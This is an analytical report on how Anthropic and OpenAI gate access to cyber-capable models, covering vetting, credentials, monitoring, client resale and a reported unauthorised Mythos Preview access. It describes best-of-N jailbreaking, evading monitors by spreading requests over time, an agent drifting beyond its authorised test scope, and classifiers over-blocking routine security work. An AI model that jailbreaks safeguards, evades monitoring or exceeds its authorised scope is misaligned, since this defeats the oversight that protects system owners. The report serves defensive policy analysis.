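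An invented example shows how both sides can be right. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 is malicious, and 95% of honest applicants have an affiliation but only 30% of malicious ones do. An applicant without an affiliation is then about 14 times as likely to be malicious as the average applicant. That is useful evidence, but the risk is still only about one in 700, so if a company refused everyone without an affiliation, almost everyone it refused would be honest. A company might accept that if a single mistake could cause an epidemic. The rule would still approve the 30% of malicious applicants who had an affiliation, which is why OpenAI's questions about insider threats matter.

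A more flexible rule would treat a missing affiliation as a reason to ask for more evidence. Carter and Butchello would allow this, since they accept a reasonable explanation when other criteria don't settle the matter. One of their interviewees wanted a person to judge the evidence instead of an automatic check. A small academic laboratory sharing its own tool may not be able to afford human review. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford it more easily, and their reviewers would have plenty to check when an independent biologist has a long publication record.

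## Controlling access after approval

Access can still cause harm after the right applicant is approved. Someone may steal the account, an employee may abuse it, a supplier may leave a way in for outsiders, or a customer may resell access. A legitimate test can also spread to systems whose owner never agreed to it. Anthropic and OpenAI have at least partial controls for each of these risks.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI |
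|---|---|---|
| Stolen login or key | Short-lived credentials; phishing-resistant login in the upper tiers | Hardware keys for individuals; single sign-on for Red; approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber |
| Dishonest insider | Background checks, named teams and user limits in the upper tiers; monitoring | Access by role or project; monitoring |
| Careless supplier | Outside testing firms apply for themselves | Ban on sharing access; credentials tied to one project |
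| Resale | Separate approval for each client service or product | Ban on resale; separate partner programme |
| Work beyond its authorisation | Confirmation that someone approves each red-team test in advance; monitoring | Advice on limiting what AI agents may do; monitoring |

### Stolen logins and keys

An individual with Daybreak Blue needs a hardware security key, a small device that holds a secret and uses it to answer a login challenge. The secret never leaves the device, so a fake login page can't capture it. OpenAI accepts only certified keys whose secret nobody can copy, sync or back up. It doesn't accept a passkey saved on a phone or in a password manager.

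In August OpenAI said it would require these keys from 1 September, but its current instructions give existing users until 1 October 2026. Anyone who removes their last qualifying key can lose their approval. To regain it, they have to verify their identity again and pass another review.

The rule also makes it easier for honest users to lock themselves out. Someone who loses every login method can start recovery with a saved recovery key, but must then wait 48 hours. OpenAI's support staff can't shorten the process, and a user who has also lost the recovery keys may lose the account permanently. But if support staff could restore access on request, a thief could try to persuade them to do so.

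Software can't press the button on a hardware key, so it usually identifies itself to a model with an API key, a long string that works like a password. Developers sometimes leak these keys by accident. Anthropic requires Defense Access customers to replace their API keys at least every seven days. If a theft is equally likely at any moment in that week, the thief can use the key for three and a half days on average.

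A key that expires is much better than one that never does, but it may still last long enough to do harm. Anthropic engineers, some with no security training, asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had working exploits by morning.

Defense Access will stop allowing long-lived keys and start requiring phishing-resistant login on 15 December 2026. Anthropic recommends workload identity federation, in which a program proves which system it is running on and receives a short-lived credential. In Anthropic's developer console, the two upper tiers already work only when API keys are switched off.

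Network restrictions can make a stolen credential useless. By default, OpenAI's developer service accepts requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from internet addresses the customer has approved, so a thief would also have to work from inside the customer's network. Anthropic's upper tiers require outbound network controls, which limit where the organisation's own machines can connect. These controls do more than address restrictions to contain an insider, or an AI agent that tries to reach a system outside the test.

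Daybreak Red and Specialized Access also require single sign-on, which lets staff use one company login for many services. When a tester resigns, the employer can close that login to end their access to the model and the other services.

The companies can verify some of these controls better than others. Anthropic's console keeps a workspace inactive until its settings meet the requirements, but Anthropic asks the organisation to attest that it runs background checks and controls staff devices.

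### Keeping access within the approved team

Daybreak is off by default for an approved company. According to OpenAI, an owner of the company's account must enable it for each named project, and a project's manager can't. The default project, where unrelated software may already be running, isn't eligible. An API key from another project won't work, and staff who use OpenAI's coding tool Codex with their ChatGPT login must also turn on a setting before making a request.

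Anthropic similarly lets customers limit access by workspace and staff role, and advises them to treat each grant of access like any other privileged account. On Team plans, however, Defense Access applies to every user, so a company can't give it only to its security engineers.

These divisions limit how many people could misuse the model, but they don't stop an authorised person from doing so. A penetration tester who wants to attack a former employer already has the right login, device and role. The upper tiers' background checks might reveal an earlier conviction, but they wouldn't reveal a recent grudge. Beyond those checks, the company depends on monitoring and on colleagues noticing a problem.

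Approved work can also exceed its authorized scope without bad intent. Suppose a red team has permission to test a payroll server. Its AI agent finds a password there that opens a system belonging to the payroll supplier, and it continues the test on that system. The supplier never agreed to the test, but the agent's next request may look exactly like the last one.

OpenAI advises customers to specify which systems and actions they have authorised, to enforce those limits through the agent's permissions, and to run the work away from production systems and the open internet. It also tells companies to name who will run the first job and who will review it. In Codex, an automatic reviewer can check actions that need extra permissions before the agent carries them out. OpenAI strongly encourages Daybreak customers to use this mode but doesn't say it is compulsory.

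Neither developer can routinely check an agent's actions against the customer's contract with the system's owner. But OpenAI requires applicants to be willing to answer questions after they get access, so it can at least ask for proof of permission when something looks wrong.

### Unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April

On 7 April, the day Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, people gained access to Claude Mythos Preview without the company's approval. Bloomberg reported this two weeks later. According to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026), they were a small group who used a private Discord channel to gather information about unreleased models. They got in through an Anthropic supplier's environment, and a contractor's employee appears to have helped. The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

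Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment. It said it had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or extended beyond that environment.

The access lasted at least 14 days, from 7 April until Bloomberg's report on 21 April. On 23 April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's statement that the group still had access. In late April, VKTR wrote that Anthropic had not confirmed whether it had revoked the access.

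The group reportedly didn't use the model for cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* says that the group stuck to simple tasks, such as making websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice them. If so, a system that looks for malicious requests would have found nothing. To catch these users, Anthropic would have needed to detect that they weren't authorized.

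The leak reportedly ran through a company working for Anthropic, so it is little evidence of whether Anthropic chose its partners well. It does show that more people are close to a restricted model than a short list of partners suggests. An application programme has the same weakness if its developer relies on contractors. David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, raised a separate and reasonable worry about invitation programmes. He told Fortune that a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access.

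### Why monitoring requires stored data

Some misuse shows up only as a pattern across many requests, which a filter cannot detect if it checks each request separately and keeps no record of it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each variation independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.995<sup>300</sup>, or about 78%.

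Since 9 June, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers from Mythos-class models, including the public Fable versions, for 30 days by default. The rule also applies to customers who buy access to these models through another company's cloud.

The policy mainly affected organisations with zero data retention, meaning the developer doesn't store their prompts and outputs. Anthropic already kept data from individual subscribers.

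Anthropic's staff can't read the stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example when an automated system flags possible harm, and each access is recorded in a log that the reviewers can't alter. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. An attacker who spreads the work over several months could still avoid detection, since the early requests may have been deleted before the later ones arrive.

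Security teams have good reason to object to suppliers retaining their prompts. These may contain details of unpatched flaws, passwords found during a test or the layout of a client's network, all of which would help an attacker who gained access to the stored data. Banks, law firms and hospitals also have confidentiality duties that may prevent them from letting a supplier's staff read their data.

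### Monitoring data that the customer holds

On 1 September, Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company designed it with more than 100 customers, including some of the largest US banks. Customers can store the activity data in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving window of that data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. They send any alert to the customer, whose staff investigate, so no one at Anthropic has to read the conversation.

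When the customer runs a red team, it may also be better placed than Anthropic to judge whether flagged activity is misuse. Red teams routinely write exploits, so their legitimate work will often resemble the misuse that the system looks for. The team's manager knows which tests are scheduled this week, while a reviewer at Anthropic would have to ask. But the customer has to staff the alert queue, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out.

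The arrangement works well against a thief or a lone insider because the rest of the organisation wants to catch them, but it works badly if the organisation is a front or the insider is the person who reads the alerts. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain what happens when a customer ignores an alert.

OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, keeps the developer more involved. According to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI can use this information to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff can't read the content unless the customer shares it, perhaps to appeal. Customers therefore can't suppress a warning, but OpenAI may suspend an honest customer on little evidence. That customer may then have to reveal confidential work to regain access.

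OpenAI previewed this system in August as a way to preserve zero data retention. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's 30-day rule. OpenAI now generally requires the system for developer projects that combine GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention. Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, so customers must request it separately.

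Anthropic is moving to EFS. Its *API and data retention* lists EFS among the available data arrangements, but the instructions for the Cyber Verification Program still say that EFS has yet to be generally released. Until EFS is generally released, Anthropic grants an exemption that lets eligible programme members who already have zero data retention keep it for Mythos 5.2. On Amazon Bedrock, only organisations with this exemption can use the programme, because Bedrock doesn't yet support human review of alerts.

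Anthropic introduced retention because checking each request separately wasn't enough, so by its own reasoning, customers exempt from retention are hard to monitor. These customers also use models with fewer cyber safeguards than those available to the public. Anthropic may trust these organisations more, but that trust doesn't help it detect a thief using one of their accounts.

### Withdrawing access

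When monitoring finds a problem, both companies can respond without banning the customer. OpenAI can block a single request, limit access temporarily or pass the request to another model. Anthropic can narrow access without ending it. A customer that keeps sensitive work in a separate project can also switch off that project without stopping its other software. Changes to a project's settings in OpenAI's developer service can take about 15 minutes to apply.

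Revoking access only prevents future use. If a thief has already obtained a working exploit, closing the account doesn't take it back, and the software's maker still has to write a patch. Fast detection therefore matters more for these models than for services where most of the harm ends when the account closes.

### Serving clients

Many organisations hire outside firms for security, and those firms may want to use a restricted model on their clients' behalf. This adds users the developer hasn't checked. If a reseller passes its customers' requests straight to the model, every request arrives under the reseller's name, and the developer can't tell from its identity checks who is asking.

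Anthropic and OpenAI both approve members for internal use first. Anthropic counts independent bug bounty work as internal, as long as the researcher follows the bounty's rules and isn't working for a client. OpenAI doesn't count security services that a company offers to others as internal, even if the company's own staff do the work. It also bans members from reselling or sharing access, embedding it in a product, or relaying requests from outsiders.

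The conditions for serving clients depend on how much control the client would have.

| Service | What the client gets | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Finished work from the firm's staff, with no access to the model | Approval for each service | Through the partner programme |
| Constrained product | A tool with a fixed defensive purpose | Approval for each product; Defense Access only, with data retention | Through the partner programme, as a product with limited workflows and selected outputs |
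| Unconstrained product | A tool that lets the client prompt the model | Not yet available | Outside the partner programme's two published options |

Under Anthropic's rules, a client of a managed service or constrained product can neither direct the model nor see its raw output. In a managed service, the firm's staff must also review everything before the client receives it. For example, a testing firm might use Claude to break into a client's web server, check the result and deliver a report. The client could learn that an exploit worked and how to repair the flaw, but it couldn't have Claude write another exploit for use against someone else's server.

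Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week. It can remove a firm that serves clients without approval. A firm with internal approval can keep its ordinary client software in a separate workspace. Team plans don't allow this separation, so a firm on one may not serve clients at all until Anthropic approves the service.

OpenAI provides access through its partner programme, now called the Daybreak Defense Network. Pipeline's *OpenAI Boosts Cyber Defenses with Daybreak Program Expansion*, which reproduces OpenAI's August announcement, names 16 partners, including Accenture, IBM and Cisco. Access to the model stays with the partner, which agrees the limits of each job with the client. Partners can use Blue or Red models. Safeguards vary with the work and can include identity checks, logging and human oversight, but the announcement doesn't specify which safeguards each job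 needs.

Firms can express interest in the programme through a form. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* says the company will contact those whose work is a good fit, but it doesn't promise them a place. So for client work, OpenAI's application scheme ends in something close to an invitation, while Anthropic publishes clearer categories and a target time. OpenAI's network does include several security vendors that Anthropic didn't name as Glasswing launch partners, such as SentinelOne, Tenable and Zscaler.

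### A few large partners or many small accounts

Giving access to 200 organisations may let in about as many people as approving thousands of individual accounts. If each of Glasswing's roughly 200 members had 25 approved users, which is the limit for Specialized Access, 5,000 people could use the model. OpenAI's April target was also in the thousands. If one user in 1,000 lost control of a login or abused it each year, a group of 5,000 would have about five incidents, whether its members were approved individually or through organisations.

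The rates probably differ in practice. A bank can manage its testers' devices, watch for odd behaviour at night and close accounts when people leave. An independent researcher has a hardware key but no security department. But the bank also has far more contractors and software suppliers than the researcher, and their mistakes could expose its access.

The damage from each incident differs too. A stolen individual Blue login gives access to none of OpenAI's specialised cyber models, while a stolen Glasswing member's login may give access to a Mythos model with the fewest safeguards Anthropic offers to customers. Five thefts from Glasswing members would be much worse than five from individual Blue users, so it makes sense for Anthropic to set its strictest user limit at the top tier.

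Large partners are more likely to have zero data retention or to hold their own monitoring data, so the developer may see the least of what happens in some of its most powerful accounts. The partner's own security team is therefore essential, and the developer has good reason to require one before granting top-tier access.

Under Anthropic's current rules, an organisation that relies on outside testers should have the testing firm apply for access itself. This addresses the supplier problem for customers' testers but not for Anthropic's own contractors, and someone reportedly got into Mythos Preview through one of those contractors in April.

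## What small security teams can get

A bank that wants a restricted model has certificates to send and staff to fill in the forms. Many defenders have neither. Three invented applicants, all in the United States, show what the programmes offer such people:

- an independent bug hunter, who reports flaws to companies that pay for them and has public credit for several
- an eight-person firm that tests its clients' systems and has no accreditation
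- a private, non-profit hospital with two security staff

### Glasswing in April 2026

None of the three could have expected to get Claude Mythos Preview when Project Glasswing began, because Anthropic chose the members itself and they could not apply to join. Open-source maintainers could apply for access separately, so the bug hunter had a chance only if they maintained an open-source project.

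Outsiders could also lobby for access. Axios reported that organisations did so for two months, but a hospital with two security staff has nobody to spare for that. Anthropic added healthcare organisations in June. It estimates that an attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people, which fits a supplier of hospital software much better than a single hospital.

### Daybreak and the CVP now

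All three can now apply to both companies, with different prospects.

| Applicant | Scheme | Tier within reach | What may be missing | Published waiting time | Main work still off limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug hunter | Daybreak | Blue | A hardware security key | None | Advanced exploit work; reduced refusals on GPT-6 Astra and later models |
| Bug hunter | CVP | Defense Access | Nothing on the published list | Two days | Exploit development, penetration testing |
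| Testing firm | Daybreak | Blue, possibly Red, for its own systems only | Hard to say, because OpenAI publishes no list | None | All client work, unless OpenAI accepts it as a partner |
| Testing firm | CVP | Red Team Access | Accreditation, which it can replace with other proof | Two weeks or more, then about a week for client work | Tests of critical infrastructure |
| Hospital | Daybreak | Blue, possibly Red | For Red, possibly single sign-on and a need for advanced testing | None | With Blue, the same as for the bug hunter |
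| Hospital | CVP | Defense Access | For Red Team Access, a red team | Two days | Exploit development, penetration testing |

### The bug hunter

Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, Red Team Access or Specialized Access. OpenAI's restriction is recent; in August it said that both Blue and Red were available to approved individuals. It now says that some individuals may have Red as an exception, but it offers no way to request an exception.

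Defense Access lets her validate a vulnerability but not develop an exploit for it. This restriction affects her income because bounty programmes usually pay more for a flaw with proven impact, and proving impact often means writing an exploit.

Anthropic has tested how much the tiers differ, using Claude Opus 5.5 and a benchmark called CyScenarioBench. The benchmark measures whether a model can plan and carry out cyber operations with several stages. Help Net Security gives the results for ten challenges with five attempts at each:

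| Access | Attempts blocked | Attempts completed |
|---|---|---|
| No CVP approval | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

Defense Access isn't meant to support operations of this kind, so the 46 blocks mostly show that the boundary between the tiers works. They provide little evidence of how often the safeguards interrupt work that Defense Access allows. An honest tester who needs the next tier would still notice the difference, because the same model completed 34 attempts without the blocks, up from 4 with them.

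She could form a company. Anthropic accepts a recent CVE credit as sufficient proof of a testing firm's skill, and it sets no minimum staff size for firms with such a credit. But the credit must be in the firm's own name, so her earlier discoveries wouldn't count. She would also have to attest to a background check on herself as the firm's only employee, and Anthropic could still refuse her.

Even Blue may take persistence to get. In *Issue with ID/Passport Verification for TAC*, Alenezi, who describes himself as a certified bug bounty hunter, reports that his identity check with OpenAI kept failing and restarting. Another user in the same thread had trouble on Windows and Android but got through on an Apple device.

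### The smaller-firm route to Red Team Access

A testing firm normally proves itself with a CVE credit, an accreditation or another credential on Anthropic's list. A smaller firm that has none of these can qualify if it has all of the following:

- at least a year on the business register
- a public description of the tests it offers
- two or more testers who hold certifications in offensive security
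- proof of work from the past year, which can be a client's reference, a redacted test report or a redacted statement of work

The firm must also attest to the same security controls as any other applicant for this tier, including accounts on its own domain and devices it controls.

An established firm of eight could probably gather the four documents in a day if two of its testers already hold certifications. Otherwise the firm has to wait while they study for an exam. A consultant who works alone can't use this route, and neither can a firm that opened nine months ago, however experienced its founders are. Either could still qualify by finding a flaw and getting a CVE credit in the firm's name.

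In practice, the requirement for two certified testers does the most to keep impostors out, because reviewers can often check certifications with the issuer. An impostor could register a company, wait a year and put up a website for very little money. A reference from a client reviewers can call would be better evidence than a redacted report, because the applicant controls what appears in the report, but Anthropic accepts either.

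The firm can have Defense Access while it waits. If it applies for client work only after getting Red Team Access, the two reviews would take about three weeks at Anthropic's target times, but reviews for this tier are taking longer than the target. Once it has both approvals, its testers can use a Mythos model for ordinary penetration tests, but not for anything that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption.

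Daybreak is a poor fit for this firm because OpenAI doesn't count services for clients as internal work. With Red approval, the eight testers could attack their own website and laptops, but not the systems that clients pay them to test. They would need a place in OpenAI's partner programme to test those systems.

### The hospital

Defense Access covers most of what two hospital security staff do, such as investigating incidents, analysing malware and deciding which flaws to fix first. They can't get Red Team Access because they are generalists who also look after the firewall, not a red team. The hospital could instead benefit from Red Team Access by hiring the eight-person firm.

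The hospital may wait longer than the two-day target if it buys Claude through a cloud provider, because access to Mythos then starts about five business days after approval.

With Daybreak Blue, the hospital gets help with similar tasks, but on OpenAI's general models, with standard safeguards on the newest ones. The application isn't hard, but OpenAI asks customers to name one person to run the first job and another to review it. The hospital's department has only two people, so it would need both.

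### Plans, keys, staff time and tokens

The bug hunter needs a paid plan with each company. On Anthropic's Pro plan, she must also buy usage credits to use Mythos. On the Max and Ultra plans, she can use up to half of her weekly allowance on Mythos and Fable combined.

For Daybreak she also needs two secure ways to sign in, at least one of them a hardware key. These keys usually cost a few tens of dollars, and a spare is sensible because a locked account is hard to recover. She should check the model before buying, because OpenAI doesn't currently accept TrustKey's T110 and T120.

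The price of using the model depends on how many tokens it reads and writes. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written for Mythos 5.2. Take an illustrative job with 50 million tokens of input and 5 million of output:

(50 × $8) + (5 × $40) = $400 + $200 = $600

A faster mode doubles the cost to $1,200. The same job would have cost $1,875 at the prices Anthropic set for Mythos Preview in April.

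If a line of code is about ten tokens, 50 million tokens is enough to read a 100,000-line program 50 times. An AI agent may well read that much, since it returns to the same files as it follows a suspected flaw, but customers can't easily predict how many tokens it will use. In Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches 'Daybreak' to Help Build Secure By Design Software*, Andrew Wesie, the technology chief of the security firm Xint.io, asked how many tokens a Daybreak assessment uses, how many of its findings are false, and what it costs to scan millions of lines. His firm sells application security, so he has a reason to raise doubts, but a buyer on a small budget needs the same answers.

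Staff time will often cost more than the model. Suppose the $600 job produces 30 reports and each takes two hours to check. Checking them all would take 60 hours, or three-quarters of a working week for both members of the hospital's security team. At $50 an hour, that comes to $3,000, five times the model bill, not counting the time needed to fix anything.

Automation could reduce those hours, but it takes work to set up. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes a "Defense Factory", in which AI agents find and fix flaws continuously. It has to connect to the organisation's code, scanners and ticketing system, and it needs isolated environments where the agents can reproduce flaws and test fixes. A software company may already have most of this, but a hospital that buys its software from others probably doesn't.

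### Subsidies

OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months, starting in the United States. *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* gives priority to operators of essential services, local governments, community banks, non-profits, open-source maintainers and other organisations with limited security resources. The hospital qualifies for priority as a non-profit. The bug hunter qualifies only if she maintains open-source software, and the testing firm would have to argue that it is short of resources.

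Small security teams cannot count on funding from OpenAI yet. *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that registering interest guarantees neither funding nor access to a model, and it gives no timetable.

Publicly owned hospitals may also have an advantage. Under a separate policy, OpenAI will approve every verified government entity for Blue at half the standard commercial price. A county hospital may therefore get guaranteed approval and a discount, while a private hospital must go through the usual review. Anthropic's public-sector scheme is smaller. According to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*, smaller public bodies below the federal level, such as local and tribal governments, may request up to $100,000 in credits for Anthropic's publicly available models. The $15 million fund would cover 150 grants of that size.

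### Getting results without direct access

A team can also use a restricted model indirectly, through a product or service that someone else controls.

| Route | Who can use it | What it provides | What it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Security | Claude Enterprise customers | Mythos scans of their own code, with severity ratings and suggested fixes | Direct prompts to Mythos, its raw output, exploits made to order |
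| Daybreak plugin | Users of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool | Code scans, patches and support for authorised security assessments | Reduced refusals for work outside the plugin |
| Partners' products and services | The partners' customers | A defined result, such as a patch or an alert | Choice of task and direct prompts |
| Defender Advantage Fund | Organisations that help open-source maintainers | Part of $35 million in Claude credits | Money for staff |

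Claude Security may be the easiest way for a company to have a Mythos model check its code, because it requires no cyber application. Anthropic charges for the tokens a scan uses, with no separate fee. But it offers the product only on Enterprise plans and only for code the customer owns, so the bug hunter can't use it on other people's systems and the testing firm can't use it on its clients' code. The hospital could scan the few programs it wrote itself, but not a patient-records system bought from a vendor. A scan also can't show whether an intruder could get from the guest Wi-Fi to the laboratory, because that depends on how staff have set up the network.

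The Daybreak plugin is open to more people. OpenAI's instructions mention approval only for work outside the plugin, which implies that the plugin needs none. OpenAI says the plugin runs its scans and stores the findings on the user's own machine, which should reassure a firm with confidential code, although the model still runs on OpenAI's computers. Follow-up questions outside the plugin's normal tasks are subject to standard safeguards unless the user has Blue or Red.

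Partners' products are probably the best route for the hospital, because it may already pay for one. Anthropic is working with vendors to put Mythos behind interfaces that each perform one defined task. For example, a tool for repairing flaws might return a list of patches but wouldn't let anyone ask for an attack. *Daybreak* invites organisations to use OpenAI's cyber models through partners' tools and services. The hospital doesn't have to pass a check or write a prompt, but the vendor decides which problems the model looks for and how much to charge.

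### Help for open-source projects

Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund pays for three kinds of work: patching live flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways other projects can copy, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. At Mythos 5.2 prices, $35 million would pay for about 58,000 jobs at $600 each. But SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 Access to More Defenders* reports that Anthropic is starting with a small number of larger pilot grants. A volunteer who maintains one library is therefore more likely to get help from a funded organisation than to get her own grant.

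A simpler option for her is OSS Scanner, a service that Anthropic (2026) launched on 8 October. Open-source projects can sign up for regular free scans by Anthropic's strongest models. Like Claude Security, it shares findings with a project but doesn't give the maintainer control of the model.

Credits and free scans don't give small teams the people to review the results. OpenAI's Patch the Planet project, built with the security firm Trail of Bits, tries to address this by having experts check findings and develop patches before maintainers see them. OpenAI reports 858 findings in 41 projects, 263 patches, and 143 patches that maintainers have accepted. Even with expert help, then, only one finding in six has led to an accepted patch so far. Some of the rest may be duplicates or mistakes, and others may still be waiting for review.

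### Legitimate work that the public models block

Teams without approval can use only the public models, whose safeguards "block most cyber work", according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). The company says anyone can still use these models to review code, patch known issues, look for flaws in source code they own and sort through security alerts.

The best-known independent complaint came from Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, on the day Anthropic released Fable 5. He tried the model on routine incident response, detection and basic forensics. CSO Online's *Anthropic releases Mythos-class Fable 5 model with safeguards for cyber risks* (2026) reports that Fable routed these tasks to the weaker Opus 4.8. If this happened more widely, the magazine wrote, the classifiers might be reacting to the subject of cybersecurity,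 not to signs of malice.

Lee's tests were early and came from one user, and Anthropic has since loosened the classifiers. He could also still use a weaker model. But his results are consistent with Anthropic's statement that fewer than 5% of sessions were rerouted, because most people who use Fable aren't doing security work. If 2% of sessions concerned security and the classifiers rerouted all of them, the overall rate would be only 2%, but a security analyst would never get an answer from Fable. A hospital deciding whether it can manage without approval would need to know what share of legitimate security requests the safeguards block, which the 5% figure doesn't measure.

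Anthropic's October tiers now list incident response and detection engineering, two of the areas Lee tried, among the uses of Defense Access. A block on such work may therefore be the intended result for someone without approval, and the remedy is a two-day application. That is reasonable to ask of the hospital, but it means a small team has to prove its identity before it can count on help with some of the most ordinary work in security.

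OpenAI likewise acknowledged in August that its own filters can block legitimate defensive work. Approved users of both programmes can still be blocked by mistake, and the two-person hospital team has the least time to find out why.

### Picking winners among security firms

Axios argued in June that the developers had become a new centre of power in the security industry. For decades, security companies competed mainly through talent, data and infrastructure, but now they also need access to models, and Anthropic and OpenAI decide who gets it.

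The early partner lists support the claim. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Uses Codex Security to Hunt Software Vulnerabilities* names eight companies that OpenAI listed as partners, all of them large, including Cisco, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler. A start-up selling a competing product has to explain to customers why it isn't on the list.

Smaller vendors advertise their admission, which shows that they expect customers to care about it. Escape, which sells automated offensive testing, announced its entry into the CVP and described the programme as access to frontier capabilities for its research. *Secure.com Joins Anthropic’s Cyber Verification Program* also came with a report on how other companies in the industry use the same access. These announcements are marketing, and they don't show that membership has made anyone's product better.

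They also support the reply to Axios that open application weakens the developers' power. Neither Escape nor Secure.com was a named launch partner in Glasswing. *ArmorCode gets verified Claude access for cyber defence* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported in August that the CVP had accepted ArmorCode, which was not a named launch partner either. A vendor that can apply, read what evidence counts and try again after a week is in a much better position than one waiting for an invitation. It can also apply to the other developer if the first refuses.

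Invited partners got the strongest models before applicants did. Lagonsin wrote that ArmorCode would get Anthropic's most advanced models, but in August the CVP still covered only Opus and Sonnet, while Glasswing members had Mythos. Applicants had to wait until October for Mythos.

The reply is also stronger for research than for sales. A vendor with CVP approval can use Mythos to study flaws, but it needs Anthropic's permission for each product or service it builds on the model, and OpenAI chooses its partners. Both developers also sell security tools, so a company that makes a code scanner may have to ask Anthropic for permission to compete with Claude Security. Anthropic doesn't yet approve any vendor's product that lets customers prompt the model. This rule treats all vendors alike, but it leaves Anthropic free to sell direct access to approved users.

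The risk for the eight-person testing firm is that clients start to treat CVP membership as an accreditation. Anthropic would then set an entry requirement for the whole trade, and the rule about two certified testers would determine which small firms could bid for work. Anthropic and OpenAI could make their influence easier to judge by publishing how many vendors apply, how many they refuse, and whether small firms wait longer than large ones.

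## Access outside the United States

A bank in Brussels or Nairobi faces the same forms, fees and checks as an American bank, but its access also depends on US government decisions. In spring 2026, the government influenced which foreign organisations could join Project Glasswing. For 18 days in June, it restricted Anthropic's strongest models so tightly that most Americans also lost access to them.

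### From about 50 organisations to more than 15 countries

About 50 organisations, most of them American, had access to Claude Mythos Preview in April. The only known user outside the United States was the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Bug's *Anthropic proširuje pristup modelu Mythos, dolazi i u Europu*. The institute's job is to test models. No foreign bank, utility or hospital was known to be checking its own systems with Mythos.

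Business Standard reports that banks, regulators and governments abroad soon asked for access to Mythos, or for briefings on what it had found. According to The Next Web, euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU member states complained that no European institution could see the flaws the model had found in systems that European banks and governments rely on daily. Australian agencies reportedly got a briefing but no access, according to Information Age. A regulator can use a briefing to warn banks to expect more attacks, but a bank can't use one to find the flaws in its own code.

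Anthropic apparently couldn't grant these requests on its own. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed adding about 70 organisations, citing security concerns. It adds that Anthropic reportedly told the European Commission to seek permission from the US administration. HWSW's *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz* reports that Anthropic needed special permission from Washington to admit the EU. Commission officials travelled to San Francisco in late May to negotiate.

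On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. It declined to name them, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Expands Access To Powerful Mythos AI Model, India Among New Participants* (2026) notes. The best public list comes from the Financial Times, which relied on people familiar with the matter. As Business Standard relays it, the new countries were:

- Canada, Australia and New Zealand
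- France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Belgium, the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland
- India, Japan and South Korea

The Financial Times also named NATO, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, the payments network SWIFT, the settlement company Euroclear, and the South Korean technology companies Samsung Electronics, SK Hynix and SK Telecom.

Most of these 14 countries are military allies of the United States, and India is the only one that isn't rich. The list includes no country in Africa, Latin America, South-East Asia or the Middle East. Anthropic's estimate that, for most partners, an attack could affect more than 100 million people doesn't fully explain this pattern. Brazil and Indonesia each have more than 200 million people, so some of their payment or health systems could plausibly serve that many. Either the reported list is incomplete, or something besides the number of people an attack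 could affect mattered, such as the US government's consent or the applicants' security.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June to organisations that already had Mythos Preview, as Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported. Three days later, on 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Mythos 5 or its public version, Fable 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

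Anthropic responded by switching off both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. An internet address shows roughly where a user is, but not whether an engineer in New York is a French citizen on a temporary visa.

Business customers made the problem harder. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that the restriction could cover foreign staff who used the models indirectly, through an internal tool or an automated workflow. In those cases Anthropic may see only requests from the company's software.

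Anthropic's current identity checks wouldn't completely solve this. Only one person per organisation has to show a document for the CVP, and it can be a driving licence, which usually doesn't show citizenship.

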